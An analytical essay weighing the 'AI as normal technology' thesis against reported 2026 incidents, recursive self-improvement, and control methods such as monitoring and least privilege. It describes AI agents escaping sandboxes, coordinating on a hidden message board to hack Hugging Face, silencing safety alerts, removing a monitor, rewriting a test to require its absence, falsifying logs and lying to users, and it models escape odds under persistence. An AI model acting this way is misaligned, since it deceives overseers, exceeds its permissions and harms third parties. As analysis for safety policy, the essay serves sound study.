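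The same formula is less reassuring when applied inside an AI developer. Suppose agents do 80% of the research work ten times as fast as people, while people keep the remaining 20%, which consists of choosing problems, judging results and approving changes. The company then works about 3.6 times as fast as before, and even much faster agents could not raise that above a factor of five. To exceed that limit, the company would have to hand some of the 20% to agents. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. An AI developer can abolish its own review whenever its managers agree to, unlike a drug company, which cannot abolish clinical trials to save time.

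Human judgment within the company is a limit on AI, but not an external one in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor need. Their "should be" matters because whether the limits are external depends partly on whether someone outside the company has made them so, for example through a law that requires human approval. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that uncertainty about alignment means developers "must avoid" recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he is discussing limits that companies might adopt for themselves.

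Computing power is a more external limit, since an AI cannot make chips by rewriting its code. But more efficient algorithms let the same cluster train a better model, so an AI that improves them can relax this limit, though not remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore more convincing for using powerful AI in medicine or government than for building it.

### The reply from the *AI 2027* side

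Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement as one of the main disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor. He and his colleagues argue that the pace of AI depends on the least careful adopters, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to look for slow adoption in hospitals, which are among the most careful. In *AI 2027*, the adopters who matter most are AI developers, who can use each new model to help build the next, followed by governments and the military.

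Events have supported this part of the reply. OpenAI's researchers increased their AI use from a little over $600 a day to $2,400 in about two months, whereas factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that spending on agents isn't the same as reorganising research around them, but that distinction is becoming hard to maintain at a company where agents log nearly six workdays for each researcher workday.

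Alexander and his colleagues also dispute the claimed limits on how fast AI can learn from the real world, such as the two decades of practice that self-driving cars needed. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, often with less than 50 hours at the wheel, so the cars' slow progress may reflect inefficient learning, and a better learner would need fewer hours on the road. This is a good reply to the view that two decades is a fixed minimum. However, a teenager has already spent 16 years watching how cars, dogs and people move, and it is unclear how an AI would get the equivalent without much contact with the world.

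Their next claim is more doubtful. They expect a developer with superintelligence to use it against the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to remove regulations. This might work on some obstacles. A regulator might approve trials faster if an AI wrote better applications or misled the regulator. But researchers would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse. The argument also assumes an AI that is already extremely good at politics, and it needs a reason to think that success at AI research would produce one.

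They accept that restrictions and monitoring work on AI systems of roughly human ability, and value them as a way to gain time, but doubt that the same methods would control a system much more capable than its overseers. They compare the situation to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still wants to know whether its own staff are secretly working for the enemy. The comparison applies well to research authority. A company can check whether an agent's code runs, but if the agent judges which experiments succeeded, the company also needs some reason to trust its honesty. Premise 4 would then depend on alignment more than Narayanan and Kapoor would like.

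Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander point by point. They wrote in the guide that he mostly talked past them, because he starts from different assumptions about how technology affects society. They are probably right, but the two sides do disagree on the testable question of whether a developer that automates its own research soon gains abilities that matter outside the company.

### Practice without the real world

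Tom Reed expects superintelligence eventually but thinks automated AI research will not produce it quickly. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI needs practice to become good at most things, and that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet contains code that programmers wrote, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice, and training on these is like trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing a game.

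Reed argues that the usual answer, that a cleverer system would learn more from less data, doesn't help when there is no relevant data. He also doesn't think a developer could simulate the data, because an AI that has never run a political campaign cannot tell whether its simulated campaign is realistic. Some facts do not exist yet, because customers and voters reveal what they want only when someone offers them a choice.

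An AI that improved itself in isolation would therefore get better at its tests without getting better at what they were meant to measure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed mentions SWE-bench, a test in which an AI fixes real software bugs. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors also fits his argument, since the agents recovered 97% of the gap on the researchers' measure, but the result did not carry over cleanly.

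This is probably the best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement, because it explains why the external limits apply to learning as well as to use. It has two weaknesses as an argument about safety. One is that AI developers sell their models to enormous numbers of people and can learn from how those people use them, so an internal research system could improve using information from outside the company.

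The other weakness is that some dangerous abilities need very little contact with the world. A computer can check whether an attack on an encryption scheme works or whether code runs faster. It can also check mathematics, though this can be laborious. OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Errors like these can be found without customers or clinical trials. A data centre that learned only mathematics and hacking would be dangerous enough, even if Reed is right that it could not learn to run a country.

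For the same reason, he goes too far in suggesting that the growing policy focus on internal deployment may be misplaced. That focus might be misplaced if the only worry were superintelligence in every field, but it makes good sense if people also worry about stolen weights, corrupted training code or an attack on encryption.

### What a company's research could do outside it

Limits outside the company slow down work that needs other people's cooperation. A new drug needs patients and regulators, and a new factory needs builders. These limits offer less protection against harm that needs no cooperation, such as breaking into a system whose owner has not updated it. An AI with authority over research could contribute to beneficial or harmful outcomes, and only the beneficial ones tend to require many people's permission.

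A bad change to a later model is a different route to harm, and it does require cooperation. Suppose an agent judges safety tests as well as training experiments, and wrongly reports that a new training method has not made the model more deceptive. The company approves the method because the evidence looks good. Customers then install the model and give it access to their own systems. Each customer grants this power for sensible reasons, but because they all rely on tests that the agent judged, their decisions spread the damage from its mistake instead of limiting it.

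Even so, research authority alone would not be enough to cause the harm. It would also take customers who give the model access, targets with weak defences, or an attacker who obtains a dangerous discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that each of these is a place to intervene. A customer that gave the flawed model very little access would lose very little. But intervention is harder when the company's own information is wrong, and harder still if a rapid advance happens in secret, which both camps have called dangerous.

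Nothing public suggests that such a catastrophe is close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece to its assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

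In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That is no longer a good description. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its successor by itself. But AI led about a quarter of the company's research by August, and METR found AI improving at nearly twice its former rate. OpenAI says it has built an automated research "intern", which carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic forecast that during the year AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days, and it now can.

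Another prediction from "AI as Normal Technology" has done better. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually increasing role in AI development, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives. The prediction was right, since the published figures show an increase without a single jump. But it does little to settle the argument, because Alexander and his colleagues also expect a continuous curve, only a very steep one, and the figures rose steeply, from under 1% to 26% in six months.

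This evidence is consistent with the distinction between capability and power, which allows for capability to grow quickly while people keep the authority to approve changes and release discoveries. The cryptographic findings show that a model can help produce an extraordinary result while the decision stays with people. Evidence against the distinction would have to show that capability brings authority with it even when people have decided to withhold that authority.

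Confidence in the external limits may depend partly on the prospect of recursive self-improvement. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers that a new breakthrough should not make them more sceptical of the thesis. But they also concede that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, so a breakthrough that brings this closer seems to be a reason for more scepticism. Suppose a reader gives the thesis a 90% chance of being right without recursive self-improvement and a 60% chance with it. If she thinks recursive self-improvement has a 20% chance of happening, her overall confidence is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If the evidence of 2026 raises that chance to 50%, her confidence should fall to 75%.

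## Power an AI obtains without being given it

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, is a harder case for premise 2 than an engineer who grants too many permissions. If power depends on the environment, a developer should be able to keep a very capable system weak by limiting its access in that environment. OpenAI thought it had done this, but the agents still gained power.

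An AI system can come to have access in four ways:

| Access | How the system gets it | Example | Did anyone grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Someone decides that the system should have it | An engineer lets Claude work on a failing cluster | Yes |
| Assumed | The system treats a vague or unrelated instruction as permission | An agent told not to post messages turns off safety alerts | Only on a very generous reading of the instruction |
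| Accidental | Someone leaves it open by mistake | An account has more permissions than its job requires | The software allows it, but nobody chose it |
| Forced | The system defeats a barrier | An agent uses an undiscovered flaw to leave its sandbox | No |

Only intended access is plainly granted, though all four give a system power by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition.

Forced access also involves somebody's mistake, because a perfect barrier would have held. But an agent with accidental access only has to use what the software allows, while an agent that forces access has to do something the designers tried to prevent. That usually takes more skill, so capability matters most for forced access. Forced access is also harder to guard against, because a company can find accidental access by auditing its permissions but can't find undiscovered flaws that way.

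### Instructions read as permission

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing routine engineering work. Zeljka Zorz (2026) describes both cases in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

A researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback from a Slack channel into test tasks, and told it not to post anything in Slack while it searched. When the misalignment monitor stalled, the agent concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed itself, and the sub-agent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings but no longer alerted anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

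In the other case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of the software that serves a model, following some existing code. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the job to a sub-agent, it loosened this instruction, asking for monitoring "as appropriate" to the existing code, and both agents treated the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

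Both agents already had permission to edit the relevant code, so neither had to break into anything. People had granted this power in the sense that the software allowed it. But the agent used the rule about Slack, which was a restriction, as a reason to remove a safeguard. Vague instructions are usually safe with human colleagues, who would ask before switching off an alarm.

The agents also gained power without gaining any permissions. Resistance from other people limits what an agent can do, but people cannot resist something they do not know about. This is a bigger problem for premise 3 than for premise 2. The agents' power still depended on their environment, but the agents had designed part of that environment themselves.

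According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. It plans to test whether its models evade misalignment monitoring in particular or don't understand why it is important. Better instructions might be enough if the models don't understand, but would probably help much less if they tend to evade monitoring, since the Astra agent had already received a clear instruction.

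### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The July break-in began as an OpenAI test of hacking ability using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most advanced public model, also took part.

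To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI (2026) made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and ran them without the classifiers that its products use to block hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through an internal service that was online. As The Stack points out, OpenAI had deliberately given the agents access to this service, so the weakness was in the service, not in the design of the sandboxes.

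Agents had begun to misuse the service two months earlier, during training runs:

| Date | What happened | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file | Accidental |
| May 26 | An agent reached the internet through the service | Forced |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | Forced |
| July 4 to 8 | The agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and agents found new ways to leave messages and get online | Accidental and forced |
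| July 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed online | Accidental |
| July 11 to 12 | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and gained control of several clusters | Forced |
| July 13 to 19 | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | Forced, with help from accounts that had too many permissions |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between July 8 and 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

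One agent also assumed access that no human had approved. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the automatic scorer. Early accounts, including OpenAI's own, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents had no need to break in.

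Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have solved and no acceptable way to give up, which left them a lot of time to look for unacceptable alternatives. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, and the company disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its package service, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the attacker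 was its own test.

OpenAI could have learned much sooner. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. A security tool also raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that the agents obtained credentials and some private data, but that Hugging Face found no evidence they had altered its public models. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Attackers who wanted to cause harm could have done far more with the same access.

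One detail of Hugging Face's response to the attack supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about building safety into models. The company tried to investigate the attack with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. It had to use GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead, according to John Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026).

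### Whether carelessness amounts to a grant

Narayanan and Kapoor could try to fit this case into their account by arguing that OpenAI did give the agents their power. Several commentators have made similar arguments. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She thinks OpenAI's story of models too capable to contain also serves to advertise them, and that the evidence points to an ordinary firm that cut corners.

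Cal Newport goes further and attributes the attack to the hacking program that OpenAI had built around the model. In his view, no agent went rogue. He also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" because its tests lacked the right safeguards.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The tools that monitor its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI says that if the monitoring it had in place by late August had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also resumed testing only days after agents had taken over the same package service. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that the company should have found a way to isolate the test completely.

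But carelessness is not the same as permission. OpenAI had restricted this access, though badly, and the agents got through by using flaws that the maker of the package software did not know about. Klonick's phrase fits the missing monitors and the accounts with too many permissions much better than it fits those flaws.

Reducing the agents' refusals granted them some power, but less than critics suggest. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack the programs in the test, but that did not amount to approving attacks on systems outside it. Some of the agents' written reasoning reflected this difference. One agent's reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and some other agents refused to take part. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

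OpenAI could not have granted the agents power over Hugging Face's servers, even if it had approved everything they did, because it didn't have that power itself. Only Hugging Face could have granted it, and it didn't. OpenAI could at most give its agents a starting point from which they might take that power.

So OpenAI is responsible for this power but did not grant it. Admitting this may not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much, because their definition of power never mentions granting. Accepting the critics' reading in full would weaken it more. If OpenAI failed because it cut corners, premise 2 is unaffected, but premise 4 becomes doubtful, because a leading AI company with strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment still failed to contain its agents.

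### Expected accidents

Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in a Fortune commentary that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. Newport also thinks people at OpenAI saw it coming, but he concludes that it wasn't very frightening, because a more careful company could have avoided it.

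The July evidence favours Newport, since known safeguards would probably have caught the agents. The October cases favour Toner. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring and tightened its security at considerable cost, yet its agents turned off some of the monitoring while doing routine work. Neither case reached OpenAI's highest severity level, and no system stopped either run automatically. OpenAI could probably have prevented the July accident, but it may not know how to prevent the next one.

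FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a calmer view of such failures. The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that even flawless management cannot prevent every failure in a very complex system. The essay compares the Hugging Face breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that copied itself onto about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the creation of the first national computer emergency response team. On this view, accidents that do limited damage are valuable because they prepare people for deliberate attacks.

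The comparison helps Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. The Morris worm had no intelligence, yet it got into thousands of computers without their owners' permission. Institutions were able to deal with software that obtained power this way long before superintelligence was a widespread concern.

However, Perrow's idea makes premise 4 harder to defend, because if accidents are inevitable even under flawless management, careful design cannot guarantee that an AI's power stays low. Perrow thought that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. People could also stop the worm by closing the entry points its author had given it, but when OpenAI repaired its package service in July, the agents found new ways through within days. FAI adds that the institutions that followed the worm took most of two decades to build, and that there is less time now.

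### What METR found before the breach

A few months earlier, METR had examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR considered means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

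METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. Lawrence Chan describes two of them in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters*. In one, an OpenAI model crashed a server that METR was using to test it and then tried to hack METR's systems. In the other, an Anthropic model combined several steps to get from a restricted environment onto the open internet.

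METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 18 of its 44 cases from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that wished to remain anonymous. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and hid something. The cases show that the July breach had precedents at more than one company, but they cannot show how common such behaviour is, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise depended on what companies chose to reveal.

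METR was somewhat reassured that none of the 44 agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But within months, during the July incident, agents developed a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In October, one agent silenced safety alerts and another removed a monitor.

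### Persistence in a fixed environment

An AI's effective power depends on its permissions and on what it can do with the flaws in them. If *G* is the access that people have granted and *X* is the access that a system can get through flaws, then

effective access ≈ G ∪ X

A company can write down *G* but not *X*, because *X* depends on the flaws, how good the system is at finding them, and how many times it tries.

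The effect of trying is easy to underestimate. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a probability *q* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An agent that gives up after 100 attempts escapes about 1% of the time, and a company could test it for weeks and conclude that the sandbox was sound. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts escapes about 63% of the time. It escapes more often only because it is more persistent, since nobody has changed its permissions, the sandbox or the chance of success on each attempt.

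To bring the risk back down to 1%, the company would have to make the sandbox a hundred times harder to escape, so that each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success. Or it could stop the agent after its first 100 attempts. This may be cheaper, but it requires someone to monitor the agent.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, and real attempts are not independent. A million attempts will all fail if the barrier has no flaw, but if it has one and the agent learns from its failures, later attempts will be more likely to succeed than early ones.

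Even so, OpenAI has seen persistence make this kind of difference. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Its instructions were to post the results of an experiment only in Slack, but the public rules of the benchmark it was working on asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the sandbox blocked. Earlier models had given up at this point, but the new one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted its results publicly. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like this, and later restored it with a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately.

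Running more agents raises the chance of success, just as persistence does. In the illustration, one agent that makes ten attempts succeeds about 0.1% of the time, but if 1,200 agents each make ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Normally, only the successful agent would benefit. With a shared message board, all the others can use its discovery too, which is roughly what happened in July.

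### What an AI will try

Persistence is more a propensity than a capability in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A propensity is how likely a system is to take a given kind of action when it can. Two models might be equally good at finding flaws, but one might keep looking after the other has reported that it is stuck. Propensity corresponds to motive in METR's assessment, but researchers can measure it without settling whether an AI has motives.

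Anthropic measured how often its models take access they weren't given by putting them in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. The sandbox was equally weak in both cases, and a loss of skill can't easily explain the drop, because the newer model was better at finding software flaws. The newer model was apparently about as able to get out of the sandbox, but about 13 times less likely to do so.

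Some of the improvement might disappear when Mythos 5.2 thinks nobody is testing it. The model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

A low propensity may also be less reassuring when a company runs very large numbers of agents. Suppose Anthropic's percentages were the share of agents that would try to escape, which they are not exactly. Of 1,000 agents, 390 would try at the old rate and 31 at the new one. If each made 100 attempts, at the invented odds above, the chance of at least one escape would fall from 98% to 27%. That is a large improvement, but no company would want to run a 27% risk every week. Similarly, about 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face, some because they refused, but the other 700 were more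 than enough to carry it out.

Propensity also depends partly on the setup around the model. After the July breach, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding program. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count this as a success for designing the environment, but these changes work by affecting what the model tries to do. Alignment has the same aim, and they expect much less from it.

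They could also reply that propensity has nothing to do with power, because power is an ability and people keep abilities they choose not to use. This is right about granted power. An agent with permission to delete a database has that power whether or not it ever uses it. But when power has to be obtained, propensity helps determine how much a system gets. Of two equally capable agents in identical sandboxes, the one that tries to escape may end up with administrator rights, while the one that stops and asks for help still has only its original permissions.

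### How much of premise 2 survives

The breach is consistent with the claim that power depends on the environment, and it does not show that capability alone is power. OpenAI's agents needed an internet-connected package service, flaws in that service's software, and vulnerable targets. The same models could not have reached Hugging Face from machines with no connection to anything else.

An AI system can gain power that its developer did not choose to give it, although readers may take premise 2 to make the stronger claim that it cannot. The system's environment contains things the developer did not plan for, including undiscovered flaws and other people's computers. A capable system can use these to gain more access, then use that access to change its surroundings further, for example by setting up a message board or removing a monitor. How far this goes depends partly on what the system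 tends to try.

The strongest defensible version of premise 2 is therefore that what an AI system can change at any given moment depends on both its capability and its actual environment, including undiscovered flaws and any changes the system has already made.

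## Whether developers can and will limit what they grant

If an AI system can gain access through flaws that nobody has found yet, its developer needs to grant it less access than would be safe without those flaws. According to premises 3 and 4, people design the system's environment and have the means and the incentive to keep its power below the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. These premises imply that the developer can and will limit access this way.

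### Control methods

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of control concentrate on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs. The other is having a person approve every action, which they think loses most of the benefit of automation. They argue that a company that tries this will end up with a reviewer who approves everything, or will lose to a competitor with a less safe system. Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests, which suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the reviewer.

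They prefer methods in between, mostly borrowed from older branches of engineering:

| Control | How it works | How well it suits an AI developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Someone assesses the system before use or at intervals | Well, but a new model or tool can make last month's audit out of date |
| Monitoring | People or programs watch for unexpected behaviour and step in | Well, if it covers every agent and no agent can edit it |
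| Fail-safe | A system that malfunctions goes into a safe state | Well for a crashed job, badly for an agent that is working smoothly on the wrong thing |
| Circuit breaker | Operations stop automatically beyond a set threshold | Well for things a program can count, such as deletions |
| Least privilege | Each actor gets only the access its task requires | Badly, because research tasks are unpredictable |
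| Reversible actions | The design lets people undo changes | Well for files and code, but not once data has left the company |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that code meets its specification | Well for a small program that checks permissions, badly for an open-ended experiment |
| Oversight by a simpler AI | A simpler and more reliable system checks a more capable one | Well for obvious violations, less well for subtle ones |

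Most of these methods work whatever the AI is trying to do. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to circuit breakers that halt trading in a crisis, regardless of the cause. A rule that stops any agent after it has deleted twenty jobs would have limited the damage on Anthropic's cluster, whether the sub-agent was misaligned or confused.

This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they say, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that control without alignment requires no scientific breakthroughs and does not seem particularly hard. They are probably right about the breakthroughs. The monitoring OpenAI had in place by late August required no new science, and it would have caught the company's agents before they hacked Hugging Face in July.

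The claim that this is "not particularly hard" is more doubtful. A company has to apply its controls to every agent, keep them switched on, and stop the agents from editing them. OpenAI's agents silenced one monitor's alerts and removed another monitor during routine work. Controls that are not hard to build can still fail, as firewalls do when hackers get into the many companies that have them.

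Using one AI to oversee another also brings back part of the alignment problem, because the overseer has to be reliable. In one of the OpenAI cases, a sub-agent warned against silencing the alerts and then silenced them itself. A simple program that flags any change to the monitoring code avoids this problem because it doesn't need good values to work, but no simple program can judge whether an agent has reported an experiment honestly.

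### What it costs to narrow an agent's permissions

Least privilege is the hardest of these controls to apply to research. A payroll program needs the same access every month, so a company can identify that access and refuse everything else, but a research agent's needs become clear as it works. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the features that make an internal system valuable, such as its extensive permissions, also make it hard to assess.

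Suppose a team gives an agent 100 overnight experiments a month and runs it under a researcher's login. The agent can read all the company's code, change anything the team has stored and use the team's whole share of the cluster. One task in a thousand ends in an accident that destroys 400 hours of work, so the expected loss is

100 × 0.001 × 400 = 40 hours a month

The company then gives the agent its own account. The agent can read the project's code and data, write to one folder, and start jobs up to a fixed budget. Anything it deletes can be recovered for two weeks. It cannot install new software. If it needs more access, it stops and asks, and a researcher grants it temporarily the next morning.

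Assume that this prevents nearly all the accidents, but that 20 of the 100 experiments now stop during the night because the agent lacks a permission. Each request takes a researcher ten minutes (a sixth of an hour), and the experiment finishes a day late. If a day's delay costs the team *d* hours of work, the monthly cost is

20 × (1/6 + d)

The narrower permissions save 40 hours a month. They take up about 23 hours if *d* is one hour, so they are worth having, but about 43 if *d* is two hours, in which case the team is better off with the old login.

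The numbers are invented. The answer depends on how much the company minds waiting, and a company that is racing its competitors minds a lot. The delays also annoy someone on the team every week, while an accident happens only about once a year on average. After a few months of requesting permissions every morning, a busy researcher may well make the temporary ones permanent.

But the burden of limiting access should fall with practice. If the agent keeps asking for the same harmless dataset, the company can give the agent's account access to it and keep the rest closed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to make this kind of gradual adjustment. The burden of stronger protections is harder to reduce. Kwon and Casper mention cutting development environments off from the internet, using special hardware to stop anyone from copying a model's weights, and vetting every software supplier.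 All of these need investment in advance and slow the work down.

Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, which may include some of the software that enforces Claude's own permissions. If so, Premise 3 should say "people approve that environment" instead of "people design that environment". People still have the authority to reject a bad design, but they may understand a design less well if they approve it than if they write it.

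### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be careful

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will be the main limit on how much power companies grant AI, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle whole tasks from beginning to end, since people are slow at specifying and supervising work. But handing over whole tasks makes the AI's work harder to follow and control, and they expect the resulting risks to discourage companies from granting too much.

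"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as its main example. Waymo has a reputation for caution and also leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to shut down when the paper was written. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax, had to sell it. The paper attributes the difference in commercial success partly to safety, which is probably right about Cruise. But a regulator revoked Cruise's licence, so the example shows the combined effect of markets and regulation rather than of markets alone.

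Narayanan and Kapoor know that markets often fail to enforce safety. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through periods of competing at the expense of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that these companies could leave the costs of accidents to other people, and that customers and workers could not easily tell whether products and factories were safe. They write that "the race goes away" once regulation forces companies to bear those costs. Regulators can do this with inspections, liability for damage or compulsory labels.

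Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of failure. When a car crashes, people can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to trace a social harm to an algorithm that chooses what people see, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

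An AI developer's internal agents resemble both. If an agent ruins the developer's own experiments, the developer usually finds out and bears all the harm. It then has even more incentive to be careful than it would with a product, because it is its own customer. But if an agent damages someone else's systems, the victim may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face did not know when it disclosed its breach. Customers also can't choose the more careful developer if they don't know how each one uses its agents.

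### Misaligned agents that escape

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the possibility that even a small company's AI agent might escape and copy itself. They treat this as a misalignment risk and argue that the main defence lies "downstream", outside the model. Better cybersecurity and sturdier power grids protect people against both criminals and escaped agents. Existing institutions also help, because their financial controls and safety rules can keep a bad decision from causing harm.

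Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the designs most prone to misalignment would be very useful. These are systems trained with reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period. One system, trained on a boat-racing game, learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expect agents like this to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

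"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment speculative and compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements could settle which. Nuclear war is different, because more research is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen.

"AI as Normal Technology" has a more serious answer to misalignment than critics sometimes acknowledge, and part of it, the case for downstream defences, held up in 2026. Hugging Face's own security staff stopped the attack on their company, although nobody there knew that the attacker was an AI system under test, let alone whether it was aligned.

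The prediction about ineffective agents has been less accurate. AI companies now reward agents for success at long tasks, though not for one simple objective like the boat's score. The resulting agents are useful enough that OpenAI's researchers each run several at once. But one of OpenAI's long-running models spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post some results.

That model failed an early test. Unlike the owners of the paperclip-stealing robot, OpenAI only paused access to its model and later restored it with better monitoring. That may have been reasonable, but it matters for premise 4 because it shows that failing an early test does not always stop a system from gaining more trust later.

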